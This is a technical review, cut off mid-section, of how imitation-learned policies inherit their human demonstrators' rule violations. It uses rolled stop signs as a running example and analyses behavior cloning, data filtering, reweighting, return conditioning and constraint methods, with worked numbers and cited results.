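# Learning from human demonstrations without inheriting the demonstrators' rule violations

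## How a policy comes to copy its demonstrators' violations

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from recordings of people doing it. They suit tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. For example, nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving, but many people drive well enough to record. Engineers use these methods for cars and robot arms. The first stage of training a language model works the same way, with the model learning to predict the next word of human text.

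The people in the recordings also break rules. Drivers roll through stop signs, robot operators skip required steps, and programmers ignore coding standards. Because successful training makes a system imitate these people well, the system will do these things too.

A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behavior is used to train the system. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of situations and actions, such as a drive. A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing an action in each situation, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action.

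### What behavior cloning optimizes

Behavior cloning, the most common method, turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning: given the situation, predict what the demonstrator did. Suppose there are $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, with situations $x$ and actions $a$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)}$$

Each term penalizes the policy for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's action. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is high, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the action broke a rule or was a good one.

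Suppose that in 10,000 recorded approaches to stop signs, the driver stops in 7,000 and rolls through in 3,000, and nothing the policy observes distinguishes the two groups. The policy can then learn only a single probability $q$ of rolling through, and its total loss is $3{,}000\log(1/q)+7{,}000\log(1/(1-q))$. This is lowest at $q=0.3$, the drivers' own frequency, where the average loss is 0.61 per approach (in natural logarithms). Obeying the law more often than the drivers did raises the average loss, to 1.39 for a policy that rolls through only 1% of the time and to infinity for one that never does.

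In two counts of real drivers, far more than 30% failed to stop fully. For *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), human reviewers watched video of 3,004 approaches and found a full stop in 1,140. In the other 62%, the driver mostly rolled and sometimes did not slow down at all. NBC Connecticut, a television station, counted more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections for *Reckless on our Roads*. About 24% stopped fully, nearly 71% rolled, and 5.5% did not stop.

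The stop-sign result also holds for whole trajectories. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) treat the loss above as maximum likelihood estimation of the demonstrators' distribution over trajectories. If the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ is finite and contains the demonstrators' own policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the clone's trajectories and the demonstrators' is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The probability of any event, such as a drive containing a rolled stop, can differ between two distributions by no more than the Hellinger distance. The clone's violation rate therefore approaches the demonstrators' rate as $n$ grows, and a hundred times as much data makes the bound on the gap between the two rates ten times smaller. The proof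 does not depend on whether the demonstrators act well, so collecting more data of the same kind does not remove their violations from the clone's behavior.

### From probabilities to actions

A policy that assigns a 30% probability to rolling through a stop sign will do so 30% of the time if it samples from its probabilities. If it always takes the most likely action instead, it will never roll through, even with the same data and training.

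Some policies output a path or a speed instead of probabilities, and train on squared error, which is smallest at the average of the demonstrations. If 70% of drivers stop at the line and 30% roll across it at 10 km/h, the average is 3 km/h, so the policy rolls through every stop sign at that speed. Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) saw a milder form of this in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*. Their planning network kept the main pattern of a human's highway driving but lost its quicker variations, which they attributed to the averaging in the loss.

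Taking the likeliest action also does not reliably reduce violations, because a policy picks the likeliest action in each situation separately. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 approaches are at quiet crossings, where 60% of drivers roll, and 6,000 are at busy ones, where 10% do. The total is still 3,000 rolled stops, or 30% of approaches. A policy that can see the traffic and takes the likeliest action rolls at every quiet crossing, which is 40% of all approaches. If 99.5% of drivers roll, the same policy always rolls, while a sampling policy would stop about once in 200 approaches.

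### Scattered errors and shared habits

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Transcendence* when a clone can outperform its demonstrators. If $k$ demonstrators with action probabilities $f_1,\dots,f_k$ all face the same mix of situations, the loss is smallest when the clone matches their average, $\bar f=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. The expected reward of this average policy is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, so a clone that samples from $\bar f$ cannot beat the best demonstrator. Lowering the temperature, a setting that shifts probability toward the most likely action, turns the average into something like a majority vote, which can beat every individual demonstrator provided they make different mistakes.

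Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess models trained on public games, leaving out games by players above a rating ceiling. At a temperature near zero, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 played at a level of about 1500, but the model with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed its ceiling. They attribute this to a lack of diversity. In their view, players rated 1000 play much like players rated 1500 who make extra random mistakes, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 is not just a matter of random mistakes. In positions common enough to measure, the players' choices did become less varied as the ceiling rose.

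In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on text by simulated experts who described a fictional world, each with an independent set of false beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, always taking the model's likeliest answer gave more than 80% accuracy. A 20% share is enough because the wrong answers scatter over many alternatives, so the right one is still the most common. At a stop sign, drivers have roughly two options and everyone who breaks the rule breaks it in the same way, so the right action needs a much larger share to be the most common.

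Abreu and colleagues add that real people often share misconceptions, in which case the vote can fail. Rule violations seem especially likely to be shared, because drivers often have the same reason to commit them. For example, any driver can save a few seconds by rolling through an empty crossing. Taking the most likely action filters out isolated errors, such as braking too late because of a sneeze, but if most drivers roll through the crossing, it also filters out the minority who stopped.

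### Violations that nobody demonstrated

An inherited violation is one that a policy commits because its demonstrators did the same in similar situations. Cloned policies also break rules for other reasons, and those violations look the same from the outside.

One is drift, in which a small error takes the policy into a situation that no demonstrator was ever in, where it is more likely to err again. In the classic worst case, given by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, a policy with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can accumulate a total error of order $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, compared with $T\epsilon$ at best. Researchers dispute how often the worst case applies. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth disappears for consistent demonstrators if the policy uses the logarithmic loss and the same network at every step. But drift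 does happen in practice. The plain clone that Acerbo and colleagues tested in simulation left its lane after a few seconds.

In *ChauffeurNet*, a paper on an early cloned driving model from Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) describe how drift could cause a stop-sign violation even when the training data contains none. In recordings, a car that is about to stop is already slowing down. A network that receives its own past motion as an input may therefore learn to stop only when the car is already decelerating. When such a network drives the car, it would never stop, because nothing would start the deceleration. To prevent this, they hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

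Another cause is missing information. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, use the term "imitation gap" for a difference between what the demonstrator and the policy observe. In their example, a car that learned from a demonstrator in clear weather drives in fog at a speed that was sensible only because the demonstrator could see the road ahead. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured the effect in the CARLA driving simulator, where the demonstrator is usually a program with access to everything in the simulated world. They limited this program to what the learner's sensors could detect (it ignored traffic lights outside the camera's view, for example) and made it more cautious where the learner would be unsure. With the same model and amount of data, the learner's driving score on long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1, while the demonstrator's score stayed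 at 73. On short routes, the learner gained about one point.

The last cause is misperception. If the system mistakes a red light for a green one, the policy drives on, as a law-abiding driver would at a green light. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, trained a cloned driving model whose planned path crossed the stop line at a red light in 7.3% of the cases they counted. Extra training on recognizing lights and stop lines, with the same demonstrations, reduced this to 6.8%, while planned stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 4.0%. The drop in crossings is small and reported without error bars, so it is only weak evidence that trouble recognizing the light contributed to some of them.

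### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a cloned policy rolls through 8% of the stop signs in a test. The cause could be inheritance, drift, missing information, misperception or any mixture of them. The right remedy depends on the cause. Discarding recordings of rolled stops won't help if the camera misses the sign, and it may make drift worse by leaving the policy fewer situations to learn from.

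The easiest check is to measure the demonstrators' violations too. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) gives a method for measuring how closely human drivers follow given traffic rules and applies it to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic. A policy that rolls where its demonstrators rolled, and about as often, has probably inherited the habit. But overall rates alone can mislead. The policy that rolled at 40% of crossings had inherited all of its violations, even though its demonstrators rolled at only 30%.

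Some published figures exclude some inherited violations by design. Sudhakar and colleagues count a model's crossing at a red light only if the human driver in the same scene stayed behind the line. This excludes scenes where the driver also crossed, but the count can still include crossings that reflect a habit the model picked up from other scenes.

Training the same model twice gives a firmer answer about which violations were inherited. One run uses the original mix of drivers and the other uses only compliant drivers, with equally many demonstrations of the same situations. Violations that disappear in the second run were inherited, and any that remain have other causes. If the second run had fewer demonstrations, the effect of cleaner data could not be separated from the effect of less data. Nguyen and colleagues used this design, but they varied what the demonstrator could see and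 how cautiously it drove, not whether it obeyed the rules.

The remaining violations can be split further. Comparing the policy's choices in recorded situations with its behavior when it drives by itself helps identify drift, since violations that appear only when it drives point to drift. Accuracy on recordings is a poor substitute for the driving test. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls low error on held-out recordings necessary but not sufficient, and Bansal and colleagues found that their plain clone predicted recorded drives better than their final model did, although it was a far worse driver. Misperception can be identified by giving the policy the true state of the traffic light from a simulator and seeing which violations disappear. In a related check, Bansal and colleagues simulated 20 scenes with and without the stop sign, and their final model behaved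 correctly in all of them.

### Conduct and outcome

Demonstrations tend to contain a good deal of bad conduct, such as running red lights, but almost no bad outcomes, such as crashes. The training data for ChauffeurNet amounted to about 60 days of continuous driving without a real collision, so the cloned policy could hardly have copied a collision from its demonstrators, though it could easily have copied a rolled stop.

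For this reason, we can learn little from collision statistics about whether a policy has inherited its demonstrators' violations. Grislain and colleagues score their policies on collisions and on leaving the road, and a policy could copy every rolled stop in the data and still do well on both. The standard CARLA score does penalize red-light and stop-sign violations, but it combines them with collisions and the share of the route completed in one number, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean more lawful driving. Nguyen and colleagues also report the infractions by type, which is the breakdown needed to tell whether a policy has inherited violations.

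### Four remedies

Two quantities matter in judging a remedy. The residual violation rate is the share of relevant situations in which the policy still breaks the rule. The performance loss is how much the remedy reduces task success, speed, capability or usable data.

Filtering removes examples with violations before training. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar test when it uses a human driver's recorded path as the example for stop-sign driving if that driver came to a complete stop. Reweighting keeps every example but gives compliant ones more weight in the training loss. Conditioning trains on every example with a label or score attached, then requests the good label when the policy is used. An explicit constraint limits violations during training or in the policy's actions at use, as Bansal and colleagues suggested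 for speed limits.

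## What filtering, reweighting and conditioning do in theory

Filtering, reweighting and conditioning all need a person, a program or another trained network to judge which recordings break the rule. We first look at what each method would do if those judgments were always right.

### The training objectives

Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the clone's ordinary loss on trajectory $i$, and let $R_i$ be a score that is higher when the trajectory complies better. A threshold filter minimizes

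$$\sum_i \mathbf{1}[R_i>t]\;\ell_i(\pi)$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the score is above the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, apply this objective to text, scoring each document by the average over its sentences or lines. They set $t$ at a percentile of the training data and go through the surviving documents several times, so that the total amount of training stays the same.

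Reweighting replaces the zeros and ones with a positive weight $w_i$. In reward-weighted regression the weight is $\exp(R_i/\beta)$, where the constant $\beta$ controls how much the weights differ. If a full stop scores 1 and a rolled stop scores 0, the full stop counts 2.7 times as much as the rolled stop at $\beta=1$ and 55 times at $\beta=0.25$. A very large $\beta$ gives ordinary cloning, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives almost the same result as filtering.

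Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtract a baseline $V(x)$, which is an estimate of the average return from situation $x$. The difference between an action's return and this baseline is its advantage, $A(x,a)$. With unlimited data, weighting by $\exp(A/\beta)$ leads to the policy

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mu(a\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

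where $\mu$ is the demonstrators' policy and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Peng and colleagues derive this as an approximate answer to the question of how to improve most on the demonstrators while staying within a fixed distance of them.

Subtracting the baseline multiplies every weight in a given situation by the same factor, as *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) points out, so it doesn't change which actions the policy prefers there, but it does change how much each situation counts. In the crossing example, 60% of drivers roll through the quiet crossings and 10% through the busy ones. With $\beta=0.25$, reward weighting counts the average approach to a busy crossing 2.2 times as much as one to a quiet crossing, because more drivers stop at the busy ones. Advantage weighting counts the average approach to a quiet crossing 3.4 times as much as one to a busy crossing. This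 matters for a network that cannot fit every situation perfectly, since it will fit the heavily weighted ones best.

Sometimes there are no scores, only a small set of checked recordings and a large mixed set. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and turn its output $d$, a number between 0 and 1, into the weight $d/(1-d)$. If the classifier sees equal numbers from each set, its ideal output is $p_{\text{clean}}/(p_{\text{clean}}+p)$, where $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $p$ are the probabilities of the trajectory in the checked and mixed data. The weight then equals $p_{\text{clean}}/p$, known as a density ratio. If drivers stop fully at every approach in the checked data but at only 0.5% of approaches in the mixed data, a full stop gets a weight of 200 and a rolled stop gets zero. *DexDICE* (2026) uses two such classifiers,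 one for high-performing demonstrations and one for safe ones.

Conditioning keeps every example at full weight and gives the policy an extra input $z$, the label or score:

$$\sum_i\sum_h \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid x_h^i,\,z_h^i)}$$

To use the policy, someone sets $z$ to the value they want. In the best-known example, the decision transformer of 2021, $z$ is the return-to-go, the reward still to come in the trajectory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the procedure: choose a target return, take the action that the policy predicts for it, subtract the reward received from the target, and repeat. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the trained network as ideally a family of policies, with the target return selecting one of them.

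The extra input can be something other than a return. *RvS* (2021) also conditions on goals, such as a place the trajectory should reach. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of text. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, labels a short run of actions as positive if its estimated advantage is above the 70th percentile.

### Why filtering and conditioning have the same target

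Suppose that every example has a good or bad label. There are two ways to write the probability that a demonstrator in situation $x$ takes action $a$ and that the example gets a good label:

$$\pi(a\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,a)\;=\;P(\text{good}\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,\text{good})$$

Dividing by $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ gives Bayes' rule for the conditioned policy:

$$\pi(a\mid x,\text{good})=\pi(a\mid x)\,\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x,a)}{P(\text{good}\mid x)}$$

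So conditioning starts with the demonstrators' action probabilities and raises them for actions that earn the label more often than average. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same formula with a requested return in place of the label.

With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and the same labels, filtering and conditioning produce the same policy. The filter keeps only the examples with good labels, and a clone matches the action frequencies in its data, which here are $\pi(a\mid x,\text{good})$. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, starts from this equivalence, noting that rejection sampling for language models (training on a model's best outputs) and decision transformers share a structure despite their different names.

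Density-ratio weights also belong here, because $P(\text{good}\mid x,a)/P(\text{good}\mid x)$ is the weight that an ideal classifier would assign to an action in a given situation. Exponential weights differ because they never reach zero. If 30% of drivers make a rolling stop and each full stop counts 55 times as much as a rolling one, the policy still rolls 0.8% of the time.

### What the rejected examples teach

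In practice, data are limited, and the network has to generalize. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare conditioning with cloning the top fraction $\rho$ of trajectories. The filtered clone learns from $\rho N$ of the $N$ trajectories, while the conditioned policy learns from all of them. A filter that rejects a drive for a rolled stop also discards a good deal of ordinary driving, such as keeping to a lane and recognizing signs. But the conditioned policy has to learn how people behave at every return, which is a harder function to fit and may need a larger network. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect conditioning to do better when the low-return trajectories contain useful information about how to act.

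Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) give a similar reason in *π*0.6* for conditioning their robot policy. They consider weighted regression a kind of filtered imitation because it discards or heavily discounts much of the data. This matters especially for a robot that learns from its own attempts, many of which fail.

But rejected examples can also do harm. If every recorded driver rolled through a particular crossing without stopping, the filtered clone has no examples from it and has to extrapolate from other crossings, where it has only seen people stop. The conditioned policy has seen the crossing many times, always with the label "bad". When asked for "good" there, it might apply what it learned about the label at other crossings and stop. It might also rely more on the crossing than on the label, and roll through. The training loss does not favor either outcome, because no example combines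 that crossing with a good label.

Conditioning also leaves the network able to violate the rules. Someone who requests the bad label gets a policy that rolls through stop signs, which is useful for testing but a risk if users can set the label.

### Detector errors and the base rate

Now suppose the labels come from a detector that catches 90% of rolled stops and wrongly flags 5% of full stops. If 30% of 10,000 approaches are rolled stops, the filter passes 300 of the 3,000 rolled stops and 6,650 of the 7,000 full stops. Rolled stops then make up 4.3% of the remaining data, down from 30%.

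If 99.5% of drivers roll, the same detector passes, on average, 995 of 9,950 rolled stops and 47.5 of 50 full stops. The filter discards nearly 90% of the recordings, but about 95% of those left are still rolled stops.

In general, the filter multiplies the odds of a rolled stop by the ratio of the two pass rates, here $0.10/0.95$, or about $1/9.5$. Dividing odds of 3 to 7 by 9.5 makes rolling rare, but dividing odds of 199 to 1 by the same factor leaves them at 21 to 1. Reducing rolling to 5% in the second case would require the detector to catch about 99.97% of rolled stops, and only about 50 examples would remain.

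Conditioning on the detector's labels gives the same results with unlimited data, since Bayes' rule uses the same pass rates.

Running the same detector over the same recordings again changes nothing, because it will return the same verdicts. Conditioning does offer another way to get more out of a weak label. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, compare the network's output with and without the good label and exaggerate the difference. This corresponds to the policy

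$$\pi_w(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,a)^w$$

where $w=1$ is ordinary conditioning. Their method is for networks that generate continuous actions out of noise, but the formula works equally well for a choice between stopping and rolling. With 99.5% of drivers rolling and the detector above, the policy rolls 95% of the time at $w=1$, 69% at $w=2$ and 2.4% at $w=4$. No retraining is necessary, whereas a change of $\beta$ in a weighted objective requires a new training run.

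These figures hold only if the network has learned the probabilities exactly. The exponent magnifies any error. If the network overstates the ratio between two actions' pass rates by 20%, then at $w=4$ the odds between them are roughly double what they should be. Frans and colleagues find that performance improves with $w$ only up to a point, after which the policy breaks down. They also find that raising $w$ helps when the label is a fixed yes-or-no function of the action, although under the formula it should make no difference.

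A larger $w$ also does not help with violations that the detector always misses. If the detector cannot distinguish a roll at 3 km/h from a full stop, both have the same pass rate, and every method based on its labels will treat them alike. When the detector's errors are random, these methods still reduce every kind of violation, but when it consistently misses one kind, they leave that kind untouched. The detector's average accuracy does not show which type of error it makes.

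### Effective sample size

The base rate also limits reweighting. With 50 full stops and 9,950 rolled ones, each full stop must count about 3,800 times as much as a rolled one for the policy to stop fully 95% of the time. In reward-weighted regression, this means $\beta\approx0.12$.

The standard measure of what such weights do to the amount of data is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

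which equals the number of examples if all weights are equal and 1 if a single example dominates. Here it is about 55. The policy is in effect learning from 55 of its 10,000 examples, nearly all of them full stops. At 30% rolling, by contrast, 95% compliance needs a ratio of only about 8 and leaves an effective sample of about 7,700.

Implementations usually limit the weights. Peng and colleagues cap them because very large weights occasionally make training unstable, and *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* warns that exponential weights can concentrate learning on a few samples. But when 99.5% of drivers roll, a cap limits how much the policy can improve. If full stops can count at most 20 times as much as rolled ones, the effective sample size rises to about 4,000, and the policy still rolls 91% of the time.

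Pandian and Baheri's error bound shows the same tension for classifier weights. If a share $v$ of the data is bad, the ideal weight is at most $1/(1-v)$. A cap $C$ below this value can bias the result, but a higher cap increases the error from limited data in proportion to $C$ and the error from an imperfect classifier in proportion to $(1+C)^2$. They use $C=2$, which rules out this bias when up to half the data is bad. If 99.5% is bad, ruling it out would take $C=200$, which multiplies the classifier's average error by about 40,000. The multiplier is so large because the weight is $d/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the classifier's output, and this rises very steeply near $d=1$. The correct output for a full stop is about 0.995, which gives a weight of 200, but an output of 0.99 gives only 99.

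The classifier is also harder to train when there are few checked examples. According to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), a severe imbalance between the two sets tends to bias the classifier's decision boundary, and density ratios estimated from few expert examples have high variance.

Sometimes it is easier to collect examples of what to avoid. *SafeMIL* (2025) works from a few trajectories with unwanted behavior and many unlabeled ones of both kinds. In principle, a density ratio for the bad data gives one for the good data, because the mixture satisfies $p=(1-v)\,p_{\text{clean}}+v\,p_{\text{bad}}$, so that

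$$\frac{p_{\text{clean}}}{p}=\frac{1-v\,p_{\text{bad}}/p}{1-v}$$

However, the formula requires $v$. If the true share of rolled stops is 99.5% and an engineer with a perfect ratio for the bad data guesses 90%, full stops get a weight of 10 and rolled stops get 0.95. The resulting policy still rolls 95% of the time.

*Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a winning entry in a robot laundry-folding competition, describes drawing examples in proportion to their weights instead of multiplying each example's loss by its weight. The two methods are equivalent in expectation, but drawing by weight saves computation because the training program seldom loads low-weight images. It doesn't make the data more informative, since the same few full stops are repeated many times.

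### Labels for whole drives and for single actions

So far each approach to a stop sign has had its own label, but often a label covers a whole recording, such as a drive or a document. Suppose a drive passes 20 stop signs and the driver has a 30% chance of rolling through each, independently of the others. A filter that keeps only drives without a rolled stop would keep $0.7^{20}$, or 0.08%, of them, although 70% of the individual approaches were lawful.

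Relaxing the threshold keeps more data but also more violations. About 11% of the drives have at most three rolled stops, and the drivers in these still roll through 13% of stop signs, a little less than half the rate in the full dataset.

How much lawful data a filter on whole drives discards depends heavily on how violations cluster. If 70% of drivers always stop and 30% always roll, then 70% of drives are clean and the filter loses no lawful approaches. Real drivers presumably fall between this case and one where all drivers roll equally often, so it helps to count the clean drives in a dataset before choosing this kind of filter.

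Labeling each approach by the rest of the drive, as return-to-go does, partly solves the problem. An approach then counts as good if the driver stops there and at every later sign, whatever happened before. In the example with independent violations, about 12% of approaches count as good, ranging from 0.08% at the first sign to 70% at the last. Labeling each approach separately makes all the lawful ones usable. For text, Korbak and colleagues found that conditioning worked substantially better with a marker for each sentence or line than with one for the whole document.

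With fine-grained labels, someone has to decide where each violation begins. A rolled stop starts well before the line, when the driver fails to brake. If a filter removes only the last second of the recording, the policy still learns the fast approach from the rest and may reach the line too fast to stop. The same problem arises in code. Korbak and colleagues mention that whether a line breaks the style rules can depend on the lines before it.

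Filtering also changes the mix of situations. In the example of the quiet and busy crossings, perfect filtering leaves 1,600 of the 4,000 quiet approaches and 5,400 of the 6,000 busy ones, so the share of quiet crossings falls from 40% to 23%. This leaves the policy with less data on quiet crossings, where drivers break the rule more often.

This effect can be much larger when labels cover whole drives. For example, if a dataset has 5,000 highway drives without stop signs and 5,000 city drives with 20 signs each, a filter for clean drives keeps all the highway drives and about 4 of the city drives. The number of stop-sign approaches falls from 100,000 to about 80. The filtered dataset has no stop-sign violations, but it has so few examples of stopping that a policy trained on it may still run stop signs.

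### Requests that the data do not support

With return conditioning, a user can request a specific score, including one that no demonstrator achieved. For such a score, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the action probabilities are undefined. The network still outputs an action, but nothing in the training data determines whether it is a good one.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out sufficient conditions for return conditioning to deliver what the user requests, in tasks of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. From every starting situation, at least a share $\alpha$ of the demonstrators' trajectories must achieve the requested return. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that an action has an unexpected result with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. And the request must fall after each step by the reward just received. With unlimited data, the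 policy's expected return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

With $\epsilon=0$, the policy achieves the requested return exactly, however rare that return is in the data. But when the requested return is rare, even a little randomness matters. Suppose a driver earns one point for each of 20 full stops and the user requests all 20 points. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.6 points if half of the recorded drives were clean. If only 0.08% were clean, the bound is about 500 points, which guarantees nothing because only 20 are available. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor for some problems, so a better proof could not improve it much.

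Limited data make rare requests even harder to meet. The bound on the additional error is also proportional to $1/\alpha$, and the share of trajectories that achieve a high return can shrink exponentially with the length of the task. In one of the paper's examples, where the environment has no randomness, the number of recordings needed grows tenfold with every two additional steps. Similarly, the share of clean drives can shrink exponentially as the number of stop signs grows. Methods that learn the value of single steps and chain these values together avoid this problem, because the data only need to include each good step somewhere, not a whole trajectory of good steps.

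Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, drop the requirement that the requested return fall by the reward received at each step. They instead request the highest remaining return that any recorded trajectory achieved from the current situation. This lets the policy combine the good first half of one trajectory with the good second half of another, and they prove that it does at least as well as it would with any request that meets the requirement. The guarantee needs a nearly deterministic environment, because where chance plays a large part, the highest recorded return may just reflect luck.

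In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) condition a policy on both a target return and a target violation cost, so users can tighten the limit without retraining. They found that simply adding the cost target to a decision transformer hardly ensures safety in practice. Part of the problem is that the two targets may be incompatible. A recorded drive may be both fast and free of violations only because its route had few signs, and no driver may have managed both on a route with 20 signs.

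Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify a further problem, which is that the policy treats the requested number of violations as a target to match rather than a limit. If a user allows at most five violations and enters a 5, the policy imitates trajectories with exactly five, of which there may be few, and ignores those with two or none. They first discard the trajectories above the limit, then relabel the others so that all of them appear to start with the full allowance. For example, a trajectory with two violations has three added to its count of remaining violations at every step. The policy thus learns to associate the number 5 with everything from zero to five violations. When the limit is zero, the relabeling changes nothing, and the method handles violations in the same way as filtering.

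The gap between a policy's actual violation cost and the requested cost is partly predictable. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) plotted actual against requested cost for trained policies. Some policies exceeded the request, some were far too cautious, and some did both at different settings. They prove that, under conditions similar to Brandfonbrener and colleagues', the gap consists of a small bias and a random part that shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. Under suitable conditions, the random part varies smoothly with the request, so a few careful trials are informative about nearby settings. Their method uses such trials to adjust the request after training while keeping the violation cost below the limit with high probability, but it requires running the policy in the real environment.

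### Rewarding luck

Conditioning on a return that is common in the data can still lead to bad behavior if outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that the return of a drive is the number of minutes saved, or −10,000 if there is a crash. Speeding saves five minutes but ends in a crash once in 1,000 drives, while lawful driving saves nothing and never ends in a crash. On average, speeding scores about −5 and lawful driving scores 0. But a policy conditioned on a return of 5 will always speed, because every drive with that return was a speeding drive, and the drives that crashed are labeled −10,000 instead.

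More data would not help, because the policy has correctly learned what drivers did when they scored 5. A filter that keeps drives with a return of 5 produces the same policy. Exponential weights based on each drive's actual return also favor speeding, because a crash can at most reduce one drive's weight to zero, which leaves 999 speeding drives with high weights.

A more modest request does not always solve the problem. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, demonstrators seldom choose a good action that nearly always succeeds, and usually choose a bad one that seldom does. If they choose the good action 1% of the time and it succeeds 99% of the time, and they choose the bad action 99% of the time and it succeeds 1% of the time, then each action accounts for half of all successes. A policy conditioned on success therefore picks the good action only half the time. No other request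 would do better, because the only other outcome is failure.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, with unlimited data, a policy conditioned on an outcome consistently achieves it if and only if knowing the outcome would not help predict how the environment responds to the actions. A return of 5 does not meet this condition, because anyone who knows the return was 5 also knows there was no crash.

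Many rule labels depend almost entirely on what the demonstrator did. Whether a car came to a full stop is up to the driver, so a policy conditioned on full stops does not learn to copy drivers who were merely lucky. This is an advantage of labeling conduct rather than outcomes. But compliance with some rules depends partly on chance. Suppose 40% of drivers accelerate toward a yellow light and 60% brake, and half of those who accelerate get through before the light turns red. If the label is "did not run a red light", a quarter of the good examples are drivers who accelerated. A policy that learns from these examples will accelerate 25% of the time and run the red light 12.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the original drivers. Labeling the decision to accelerate would avoid this problem.

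Paster and colleagues propose averaging out luck when only outcomes are available. Their method, ESPER, groups trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group helps predict the actions but not the chance events. It then labels each trajectory with the average return of its group. In the speeding example, all the speeding drives would get a label of about −5, so requesting the best available return would lead to lawful driving. In a small gambling problem where a safe action always returns 1, a standard decision transformer averaged about zero and ESPER averaged 1. Learning the groups is difficult because it requires a good model of how the environment behaves.

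In a more recent reply defending conditioning, Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate if the label matches the true goal. The relative improvement in each situation is at least the squared coefficient of variation of the success rate across the demonstrators' actions, a measure of how much the choice of action matters. When the choice matters little, conditioning barely changes the policy. In his example, demonstrators choose equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better option would raise it to 50.5%.

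When demonstrators break rules, a policy that barely differs from them can still be a serious failure. If a rolled stop leads to a crash once in a million approaches and a full stop once in ten million, conditioning on the absence of a crash reduces the share of rolled stops from 30% to 29.99998%. The policy is no worse than its demonstrators, as the theorem guarantees, but it has inherited practically all of their violations.

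A stricter standard for success can speed up the improvement, up to a point. Russo illustrates this with 100 options whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. One reliably yields around 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 and often yield close to 0 or close to 1. If demonstrators choose at random and each payoff serves as the probability of a good label, conditioning on a good label raises the reliable option's share only from 1% to 1.8%. Counting only fairly high payoffs as successes raises it further. But if the threshold is 0.99, the reliable option meets it just 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile option about 6%, so conditioning favors the volatile options and lowers the average payoff.

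## What explicit constraints do in theory

To use an explicit constraint, engineers first set a limit on how much the policy may break the rule. They then train the best policy they can within that limit. Filtering, reweighting and conditioning set no such limit, so engineers usually find out only after training how often the policy still breaks the rule.

### The constrained problem

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a series of situations in which the next situation depends only on the current one, the chosen action and chance. The constrained version gives each step a violation cost as well as a reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

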